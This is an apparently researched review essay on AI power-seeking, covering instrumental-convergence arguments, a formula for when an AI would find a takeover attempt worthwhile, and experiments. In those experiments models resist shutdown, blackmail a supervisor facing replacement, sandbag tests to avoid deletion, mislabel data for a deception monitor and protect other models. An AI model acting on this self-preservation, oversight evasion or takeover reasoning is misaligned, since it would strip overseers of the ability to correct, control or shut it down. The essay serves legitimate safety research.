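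Drexler replies that customers pay for what a system does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and don't need it to be an agent with open-ended goals. This is true of many jobs, but keeping people involved takes up their time. Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours, and an AI system can do it in 40 steps. If someone spends 15 minutes approving each step, the job still takes ten hours of human work. If they check only the result, it takes 15 minutes. A company that trusts its system to act alone could then get 40 times as much done as one that approves every step with the same staff.

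How people used agents in 2026 gives both sides some support. Agents could finish tasks that take a person a working week, and the Claude agents that found a new enzyme system did so with only high-level direction from scientists. But people had set these tasks, and each task had an end, much as Drexler predicted.

The AI that won a fortune betting on Kalshi fits Drexler's picture less well, because making money has no natural end. In 2019 he warned that a system with unrestricted internet access and the goal of making as much money as possible might bet on prices falling and then crash a power grid to make them fall.

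### What long tasks teach

Developers who want only a useful worker might still end up with a system that has goals. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares argues that a system able to finish long tasks will "want" things in a behavioural sense, meaning that it keeps pursuing its target despite obstacles. Suppose developers reward a model for completing week-long software projects. They can't anticipate every missing file or broken tool, so training favours whatever helps the model notice a setback and find another way to finish. The model would learn to plan even if nobody intended to teach it planning.

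Yudkowsky and Soares add in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* that the resulting goals may not be the ones developers intended. Evolution favoured people who had many surviving children, but it did so partly by giving them separate desires, such as for hot meals. These desires served reproduction until people became clever enough to invent birth control.

One participant in the discussion of Soares's post agreed that such a system would want something, but doubted that it would have to have long-term goals. This is a good objection. To finish a project by Friday, a system has to care about the state of the project on Friday, but it doesn't have to care who controls the world in 2050. Even this short-term goal, however, gives it a reason to avoid being shut down on Wednesday, or to take computing power that belongs to someone else.

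### If a system is only partly goal-directed

A future system might fall between a calculator and a single-minded maximiser. Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how goal-directed and intelligent a system is and what it can do. A superintelligence might plan skilfully during a task and do nothing between tasks, or pursue goals only in some situations.

The motive claim is hard to defend for such systems if it is meant to cover most goals a superintelligence might have, because so many useful goals are short and limited. One can still defend the narrower claim that a system planning for results in the world has some reason to gain power if its goal lasts long enough, or is open-ended enough, for that power to help achieve it. This claim requires only that the system sometimes prefers one result to another and plans accordingly, not that it maximises expected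 utility or has complete preferences.

The strength of this reason would depend partly on the jobs people give a superintelligence. Suppose a company gives it one week to cut the company's electricity bill. Access to more of the company's accounts might help, but taking over the power grid would probably take too long. If the company instead asks it to keep costs as low as possible for the next 30 years, and lets it continue its plans from week to week, controlling the grid could be well worth the effort.

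## When seeking power would be worth the risk to an AI

An AI told to keep a company's costs down for 30 years might gain a lot by controlling the power grid, but it might also get caught. If engineers would probably notice the attempt and switch the AI off, it would do better to negotiate a cheaper electricity tariff. With the same goal, it would have much less reason to hold back if nobody could stop it.

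Some researchers therefore think that whether an AI would seek power depends on how easily it could take control. The easier that is, the more goals would give it sufficient reason to do so. These researchers agree with critics such as Thorstad and Gallow that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power is useful, but they also agree with Omohundro and Bostrom that in some situations nearly any agent would.

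### Choices by an agent with unknown goals

Tarsney asks what we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its goals. He represents its situation as a decision tree, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

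He then imagines a "random agent", which maximises expected utility but has randomly drawn values. The draw favours no outcome over any other, rules out no pattern of values, and almost never produces an agent that values all outcomes equally. Suppose this agent must choose between two positions, one of which gives it more of some kind of power. That kind of power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to.

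A set of lotteries can be larger in several ways. In the simplest case, one position offers everything the other does plus something extra. Suppose one menu has tea and coffee, and another has tea, coffee and juice. An agent that likes juice best picks the longer menu, and any other agent tosses a coin. If the agent has a single favourite, equally likely to be any of the three drinks, it picks the longer menu with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

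Sometimes having more power is better for every agent. Suppose an agent can choose any one of three outcomes and give it a 50% chance, leaving the other two at 25% each. With more money, it could give its chosen outcome an 80% chance, leaving the others at 10% each. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others does better with the money.

Positions that lead to different outcomes are harder to compare. Tarsney compares them by relabelling the outcomes, but extra options may then not attract the agent at all. Suppose one position offers a single lottery, with a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. The other position offers a choice between two lotteries. One gives A a 1/3 chance and B a 1/2 chance, the other gives A 1/6 and B 2/3, and both give C 1/6. If we swap the labels A and B, the single lottery becomes the first of the pair, so the pair offers more power in this sense.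 But both lotteries in the pair make B more likely than A, while the single lottery makes A more likely than B, so a random agent is as likely to choose the single lottery as the pair.

| What the more powerful position offers | Does a random agent choose it? |
|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries, and more | More likely than not (strict) |
| All the other's lotteries, with room to improve on them in every direction | Certainly (absolute) |
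| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least as likely as not (weak) |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | More likely than not (strict) |

Gallow objects that, on some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his own results also show that agents may take risks to get power. In the example with money, an agent that cares about only one of the three outcomes has a 50% chance of getting it without the money and an 80% chance with it. The agent would accept up to a 37.5% risk of losing everything to get the money, because at that risk its overall chance of getting the outcome is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as without the money.

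Tarsney's definitions also cover survival, because an agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing, the only option death would leave it, and has other options too. But real choices seldom fit the definitions this neatly, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up some other option.

### Removing one outcome or boosting one

We might hope to solve this by giving every position a score for how much power it confers. Tarsney proves that no such score could work for all random agents. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent has to choose between two powers:

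- **Removing one:** the agent rules out any one outcome, and the other nine each have a 1/9 chance.
- **Boosting one:** the agent raises any one outcome to a 3/12 chance, and the other nine each have a 1/12 chance.

An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers to remove the bad one, because it is then certain to get an outcome it likes. Boosting a good outcome would give it only an 11/12 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to boost it, because that gives it a 3/12 chance of getting that outcome, while removing another outcome would give it only a 1/9 chance.

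Neither removing nor boosting is therefore the greater power for every agent. Scoring removing higher would be wrong if nearly all the agents drawn were hard to please, and scoring boosting higher would be wrong if nearly all were easy to please. To predict which power an AI would want, we need to know something about its goals. An AI that would be content with almost any future, for example, might care only about preventing a few disasters, such as its own destruction.

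### Nearly absolute power

The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer another position, because with absolute power it could always get the outcome it liked best. An agent is unlikely to get quite this much power, but nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the probabilities makes only a small difference to expected utility. Tarsney expects it to tempt most such agents unless their prospects without it are already very good, or they would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

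The example with ten outcomes shows how much good prospects matter. Suppose an agent could give any outcome a 99% chance, with the last 1% spread evenly over the other nine. For the agent that likes only one outcome, this is almost four times as good as boosting. The agent that dislikes only one outcome would have about a 99.9% chance of getting something it likes, slightly worse than the certainty it gets from removing the outcome it dislikes.

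Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many rival powers, much like ours. Even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power, and trying to get more is risky and can mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. In such a world, knowing that power is useful may not help us much in predicting what AI systems will do. He leaves open how likely a random agent would be to seek power if it had only a limited chance of success and stood to lose a lot if it failed.

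### The odds an AI would need

Carlsmith now believes that his earlier work, including the 2021 report with the six premises, left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. An AI with some incentive to seek power won't necessarily do so, because it will compare its best plan for taking power with its best alternative.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how bad it would be to get caught, how much she likes her present life and how much she minds lying and stealing. An AI would weigh similar things. We can put them into a formula, in which an attempt to take power is worthwhile if:

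p > (B + c − F)/(S − F)

- **p** is the chance of success, as the AI estimates it.
- **S** is how much the AI values the situation it would be in if it succeeded.
- **F** is how much it values the situation it would be in if it failed.
- **B** is how much it values its best peaceful option, such as continuing to cooperate with people.
- **c** is how much it objects to the means it would have to use, such as deception or violence.

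The formula comes from comparing B with the value of an attempt, which is pS + (1 − p)F − c. It assumes that the AI prefers success to failure, and it simplifies Carlsmith's framework by counting c whether or not the attempt succeeds.

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the AI doesn't mind what means it uses. It then needs better than a 90% chance of success if its peaceful option is worth 0.9, but only better than 20% if that option is worth 0.2. If the peaceful option is worth 0.6 and the AI's objection to the means lowers the value of trying by 0.5, the formula gives a required probability of 1.1. That is impossible, so the AI would not try even if it were sure to win.

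How much a peaceful option is worth to an AI depends on how quickly additional resources lose value to it. Suppose people offer it 1% of the world's resources, and taking over would give it all of them. If twice as many resources are always worth twice as much to it, the offer is worth 1% as much as taking over. If their value to it rises with the square root of the amount, the offer is worth 10% as much. If it wants only to prove a few theorems, 1% of the resources may be worth almost as much as all of them.

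*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) examines how the risk of shutdown affects this choice. Suppose an AI receives one unit of reward at each step and values every step 1% less than the one before. If people have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 units. Taking control is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 99 units, because the AI gives up the first step's reward but can't be shut down afterwards. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so this AI would attempt one unless the attempt carried a penalty of more than about 49 units.

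If a takeover could fail and leave the AI with nothing, the AI would need about a 51% chance of success to make it worth trying, even if taking over had no other drawback. If people reduced the risk of shutdown to 0.1% per step, cooperating would be worth about 91 units to the AI, and it would need a 92% chance of success. So a threat to shut an AI down can make it more likely to rebel. Saklakov argues that peace can't last with an AI that would lose nothing by taking over, because people who expect an attack will try to shut it down first. This argument is much weaker if takeovers often fail, since the AI might then prefer to cooperate.

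### When success is almost certain

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for catastrophe leaves out most of these considerations because it assumes that a superintelligence could take over very easily and in many different ways. Carlsmith thinks this goes slightly beyond assuming a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination.

If p, the chance that a takeover succeeds, is close to 1, the AI can ignore how bad failure would be. It may also find a way to take over that it mostly doesn't object to. An AI that won't lie could look for a plan that involves no lies, or one that deceives people without counting as lying by its own definition. It would then take over if the result were even slightly better than its peaceful option. In a version of Bostrom's paperclip example that Carlsmith cites, a system takes over the world just to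 make sure it has made a single paperclip. That makes sense only if takeover is this easy. If the system is already 99.9% sure of its paperclip and would lose it in a failed takeover, it needs a better than 99.9% chance of success.

Carlsmith suspects that well-chosen prohibitions could block more plans than the classic argument implies. Developers could train a system not to lie, manipulate people, hack anything or do anything that people would disapprove of at the time, and most plans for taking over would break at least one of these rules. However, this would work only if training instilled the rules reliably.

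He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage, especially if AI improved very quickly. But it would arrive in a world with many slightly weaker AI systems, some guarding it and others working for rival companies. Its lead would also matter less if robot factories took ten years to double instead of one.

People would then depend on the other systems, which might join in. A shared takeover is worth less to each AI if their goals differ. Suppose four of them split the world equally, and each values resources in proportion to how much it gets. If the whole world is worth 1, success is worth 0.25 to each, and none would give up a peaceful option worth 0.3. Copies of one model might have the same goals, though, in which case they would lose nothing by sharing. Carlsmith is more optimistic about denying any single AI the ability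 to take over than about denying it to a group.

### When one agent's power reduces another's

An AI could gain power without taking any from people. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all of whom would accept any topping that one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any, because nobody insists on a topping. But if two people want different things and neither will defer, one can be sure of getting their way only if the other can't prevent it.

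Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish the power to achieve a goal even when things go wrong from control over resources that matter to humanity. Someone travelling to the airport with enough money for a taxi has more of the first kind of power than someone who would be stranded if the bus broke down, and doesn't need to own the bus company to have it. Levinstein and Rushing expect an AI with goals to seek this kind of power, but they are much less sure that it would try to control humanity's resources.

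However, backup plans can harm people. An AI might protect itself against a power cut by buying a generator, which harms nobody, but the surest way to avoid being switched off is to take away people's ability to do it. Levinstein and Rushing think conflict is more likely if an AI sees people as a threat to its survival, or needs large amounts of a material that people also need. The two estimate a chance of about 25% that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatened humanity's existence.

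In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think such conflicts are likely because computing uses a lot of physical resources and people intend to stay in control of the systems they build. An AI that wanted nothing from us might leave for space, but that would not end the danger, because AI companies want systems that do useful work and would build another one.

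### Whether conflict would mean destruction

*AI Survival Stories* sets out four ways humanity might survive advanced AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If neither happens, the systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each faces serious difficulties. They use "destroy" to cover extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices.

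In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc defends the hope that AI systems will have no reason to destroy us. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argued that AI goals will conflict with human goals, partly because companies will build AI workers to compete with other companies. Svarc points out that nation-states also plan far ahead, favour some people over others and come into conflict, but this alone is not a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. We would also want to know how they might do it, for example with nuclear weapons, and what the people in charge of those weapons are like.

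Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only if each side can seriously hurt the other. People might be unable to hurt a superintelligence enough to deter it. A state that attacks a nuclear power has poor odds of success and would suffer terribly if it failed, while a superintelligence might face neither problem. They add that war between states could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction within the next few thousand years, the period they are considering.

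This answers the comparison with states, but not Svarc's other example. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but more of either isn't always better for him. He holds back from seeking more because he already has most of what he wants, not because he fears failure. An AI in that position might leave people alone even if it were certain to win. Svarc argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger thesis than Bostrom's. This stronger thesis, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk, holds that for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best chance of getting what it wants overall is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

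Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this, but doubt that AI systems will be so contented. People might keep destroying AI systems and replacing them with better ones, take everything the systems produce, and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for survival or power would then be more likely to end in catastrophe. They suggest multiplying the chance that an AI seeks power, the chance that people treat it very badly, and the chance of catastrophe if both happen. Illustrative values of 50%, 40% and 20% give a 4% chance of catastrophe.

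Svarc is right that the usefulness of power doesn't establish the stronger thesis. Cappelen and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that these considerations should lower our confidence in a good outcome by a few percentage points.

### Peace on bad terms

Even if no AI ever finds it worthwhile to attack, people could still lose most of what they have. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI as two sides bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. Each side will accept any deal better than what it would get if the talks failed. Failed talks could leave people much worse off than they were before AI, so they might accept a peaceful deal that left them poorer than if AI had never existed.

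Suppose AI lets people produce ten times as much from the same resources. In Mohseni's model, people then need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people will agree to let them have more than that only if it would lose more by going without their cooperation. If it could produce 95% as much without them, and they couldn't damage it, it would offer at most 5%.

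Once an AI needs nothing from people, people can get more than a tenth only if they could destroy more than a tenth of what it can produce. Mohseni assumes that this leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable, because the same sabotage would destroy a smaller share of its output. Once the leverage has shrunk, people do as well as before only if the AI cares about them. The model treats all AI systems as one side and all people as another, so it leaves out the possibility that some AI systems would side with people.

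Cappelen and colleagues consider a world with many superintelligences, only some of which are aligned with human values. If half of them are aligned and they all bargain peacefully, people might end up with about half of the world's resources. Most people would prefer this to a single superintelligence with a 50% chance of being aligned. But the single superintelligence could be preferable if the many AI systems fought, or if the misaligned ones were more capable or could easily destroy humanity by themselves.

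### Making cooperation the better choice

Several ways to discourage an AI from seeking power follow from this threshold. Carlsmith groups them into controlling what an AI wants and controlling what it can do. He compares this with how societies prevent crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Neither method has to work perfectly. Suppose that success is worth 1 to an AI, failure 0 and its peaceful option 0.6, and that it has no objection to the means. With a 70% chance of success, it would try to take over. If better security cut its chance to 65%, and training gave it an objection worth 0.1, it would need a 70% chance and would not try.

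People could also make the peaceful option more attractive. Mohseni describes a proposal by Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib to let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they can gain more from trade than from conflict. But Salib and Goldstein leave out the most capable systems, which might not need people or have anything to fear from attacking them.

Making failure worse for the AI would also raise the chance of success it needs before seeking power is worth the risk. If failure were worth −1 instead of 0, an AI with a peaceful option worth 0.2 would need a 60% chance instead of 20%. Carlsmith urges great caution about this approach, for ethical as well as practical reasons. If the AI expected people to punish it whatever it did, its peaceful option would get worse too.

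An AI can also wait, and its chances may improve as people come to rely on it. Suppose it has a 40% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance in a year. If there is a 70% chance that its developers will replace it before then, waiting gives it a 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% chance, so it would do better to act now. If the risk of replacement is only 10%, waiting gives it an 81% chance. Replacing models often could therefore provoke an early attempt, but that attempt would be more likely to fail than a later one.

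## What experiments on trained models show

Nobody can yet test a superintelligence, but researchers can give existing models a reason to resist shutdown or break a rule, and count how often they do it. The counts are hard to interpret because a model that resists shutdown may be trying to finish its task, following unclear instructions, treating the situation as a test, or imitating the rebellious AI from stories in its training text. Or it may have a stable motive to keep running, which would also appear in quite different situations. Bad behaviour alone can't show which explanation is correct, as *Model Incrimination* (2026) argues, so the most useful experiments change one thing at a time.

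### A shutdown warning during a maths test

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown experiment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

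An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the model was told that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) suspected that the models were unsure which instruction to follow. They rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's because they counted a model as complying only if its very next step triggered the shutdown.

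| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative, because a model with a strong drive to survive should resist replacement, and should resist shutdown whether or not it has finished its work. Gemini did neither, so the unfinished maths is the better explanation for its resistance. The clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most. According to *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Schlatter's team had also found that telling models they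 would never run again modestly increased resistance in those that already showed it.

Gemini also seemed to treat the shutdown notice as a possible trick. In a third of the cases where it failed to comply with the original version, its written reasoning included the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. Failures were rarer when an instruction to allow shutdown was added, but the same possibility appeared in the reasoning for 89% of them.

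In the comments on the DeepMind post, one reader objected that the model's behavior was still instrumental convergence, because it had inferred that shutdown would stop it from finishing and had merely given more weight to a clear instruction once it had one. One of the researchers answered that resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task is very different from a general motive to survive. If developers can give a model its goals in plain words, they can also tell it to put obedience first.

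The reader understood the argument for power-seeking correctly, since Omohundro's chess robot has no survival instinct either. But the researcher was right that a motive is much less dangerous if adding a sentence to the instructions removes it.

Thorstad thinks Palisade's results are weak evidence about whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. He points out that the experiment used a single task in which disobedience hurt nobody, that clearer instructions stopped the resistance in several models, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained. The lack of harm is his strongest reason, since a model that ignores a shutdown notice to finish some sums might obey one to save lives. The point about Grok 4 is weaker, because the three most capable models all resisted when they weren't instructed to allow shutdown.

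### Requests that a model can check

Newer models have mostly done better, and on more realistic work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a stop request partway through records of programming tasks and of real developers' sessions with an AI, then recorded how each of seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Over 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4% in the developers' sessions.

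In smaller experiments, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and also planted fake stop requests in files that the models read while working. A model should ignore a fake request, because otherwise anyone who could edit a file could switch it off. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, could check the request | Failed to stop, could not check it | Stopped for a fake request |
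|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Fable 5's failures to stop look more like caution about impostors than a wish to keep running, because they disappeared once it could check who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when asked, but it usually did so for impostors too. Without a signature check, the test would have made Fable 5 look far more resistant to its operator than it was.

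Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61% of failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Models often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. One model, told to stop because its budget was running out, decided to "quickly apply the fix". But on the first set of programming tasks, models gave no explanation for about half of their failures. In nearly a fifth of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which may only have been a mistake.

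### Blackmail and the threat of replacement

Some behaviour is harder to attribute to unfinished work. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails. In the best-known scenario, a model learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's summary of its later research.

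Lynch's team tested the threat of replacement and a conflict over goals separately. In one version of a related test, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least sometimes because of a conflict alone between their goal and the company's. The rates ran from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. In a version of the blackmail test, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would pursue the same aims, but most models still blackmailed the supervisor. A wish to finish the job does not explain this, because the replacement would have finished it.

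That still doesn't establish that the models wanted to survive. Some doubted the claim that the replacement had the same aims, and others reasoned that removing them must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the behavior came from a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion about the set-up.

Models may also misbehave because they are acting out a story. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a similar test, in which it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though a stable motive should not depend on a name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way AI characters in its training text usually behave. When the AI was named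 Claude, the model acted more like the well-behaved character Anthropic had trained it to be, although it still misbehaved fairly often.

Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of trials when it wrote that the events were real, but in only 6.5% when it wrote that someone was testing it. This suggests that such tests could understate how often a model would misbehave in real situations. However, the experiment did not assign those beliefs at random, so perhaps Opus 4 tended to call the situation real when it was already leaning towards blackmail.

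### Whether usefulness drives the behaviour

If the argument for power-seeking is right, a system will break a rule when doing so helps it reach its goal. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven computing jobs with no villains or secrets, such as covering a budget shortfall. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules, such as taking another team's credits. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or about 5%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

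Telling the models that success was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut. Blocking the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut could finish the job, raised the rate from 2% to 18%. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it about 8% of the time if it helped with the job and 0.5% of the time if it didn't. Omohundro's argument predicts this difference, but a sensible employee would also use a permitted shortcut only if it helped.

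The forbidden shortcuts are more worrying, though most looked like persistence rather than a plan against anyone. In 74 of the 83 cases where the logs confirmed that a model took a shortcut to do its job, it had tried the approved procedure first. In a small follow-up with the approved procedure blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 trials. Giving them a way to report the problem cut this to 4 of 18, as did reminding them of the policy. An acceptable alternative therefore seems to affect what these models do, much as it does in Carlsmith's account of when an AI would rebel.

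*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much models' rule-breaking depends on its usefulness, compared with influences that a calculating agent should mostly ignore. The researchers collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models in 11 scenarios. They varied six strategic factors, such as whether breaking the rule would achieve anything and whether people would review the model's actions, and six factors they considered non-strategic, such as the date in the scenario and instructions to act independently.

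The two groups of factors predicted behaviour about equally well. If the models were behaving like the agents in Bostrom's argument, the strategic factors should have mattered much more. The balance did not clearly shift in more capable models, although some evidence suggested that they reacted more strongly to a conflict between their goals and people's. The researchers acknowledge that the division between the groups is debatable. For example, they counted an explicit instruction to avoid misaligned behaviour as non-strategic, but an agent whose goal was to obey would have good reason to care about it.

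Järviniemi and colleagues also found that models typically did nothing wrong in the first versions of these scenarios, so they adjusted the scenarios until some models misbehaved. Other researchers have done the same. AISI acknowledges that when researchers search for bad behaviour, their results leave it unclear how common that behaviour is in ordinary use.

### Whom the resistance protects

The most direct evidence that some models favour their own survival comes from pairs of scenarios that differ only in who stands to lose. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from late 2026. A simulated person left each model to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or report its own mistake. The models tried to prevent, delay or reverse their shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini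 4 Argon to 64% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These rates are high partly because the scenarios combined several pressures towards resistance and the count includes models that objected and then complied. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person, which might be reasonable.

The matched pairs are easier to interpret:

| Decision | Rate in the first version | Rate in the second version |
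|---|---|---|
| Whether to do badly on a knowledge test | 24% when a high score means the model's deletion | 5% when the score changes nothing |
| Whether to mislabel data for training a deception detector | 21% when it will monitor the model | 7% when it will monitor another AI or a person |
| Whether to keep a memory the model should delete | 54% when it holds a clinic's only notes | 10% when it holds no such notes |
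| Whether to protect a service from a budget cut | 64% when it is an ordinary tool | 51% when it is the model itself |

Unclear instructions and unfinished work don't explain the first two pairs, because the work stayed the same and only the consequences changed. In the other two pairs, the models were protecting something besides themselves. The gap in the last pair could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that models care more about tools than about themselves.

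Different motives may therefore lie behind similar behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the threat of deletion with a milder restriction, the share of episodes in which a model resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but a motive to survive combined with a separate motive to finish the task would produce this pattern. Role-play would produce it too, since a fictional AI would also resist deletion more than a restriction.

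Recognising the test does not seem to be the main cause here. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B wrote in nearly every episode that it was probably a test, yet they resisted in 29% and 48% of episodes respectively. Telling models that they were being evaluated only reduced resistance from 68% to 60%.

Models sometimes also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models acted to save other models from shutdown, even though the prompts didn't stress the importance of a task. Loyalty learned from human writing might explain this better than self-preservation does.

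### How far a prompt can shift the rate

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested how much a short instruction at the end of a prompt changes a model's answers. Each of 76 written scenarios gave the model an opportunity to propose a strategy such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people. Qwen3-30B Instruct proposed or endorsed such a strategy in 82% of its answers when the instruction urged it to keep working without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed, and in 3% when the instruction forbade such strategies.

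So a rate means little without the prompt that produced it. Fortune reports that a Google DeepMind team found much the same with agents. The agents' scheming to preserve themselves dropped to almost nothing when the prompts did not stress the importance of their goals, and businesses almost never use such language. This helps companies that want obedient systems, but someone who wanted a power-seeking system could also get one by changing the prompt.

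The 76 scenarios come from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), in which Yufei He and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results, and Soares's argument about long tasks suggests that this should teach it to get past obstacles. Hoscilowicz did not test reinforcement learning separately but compared ordinary versions of Qwen3 with versions built for longer reasoning. With the encouraging prompt, the smaller reasoning model proposed instrumental strategies more often than its ordinary counterpart (82% against 72%), while the larger one proposed them less often (73% against 82%). With the forbidding prompt, both reasoning models had slightly higher rates. Any effect of training for longer reasoning is too small or too inconsistent to show up clearly in these results.

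### What training changes

Training can greatly reduce these tendencies, but how much depends on the examples used. Kutasov and colleagues began with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in very similar situations cut the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to 3%.

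Training the model on conversations less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, matched the best result from the test-like examples with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model also did better on a broader check for misbehaviour. Separately, training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about admirable AIs cut one measured rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the drop is further evidence that models had been imitating fictional AIs.

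Training a model on cases like those in a test can make its score misleadingly good. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and it then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such cases.

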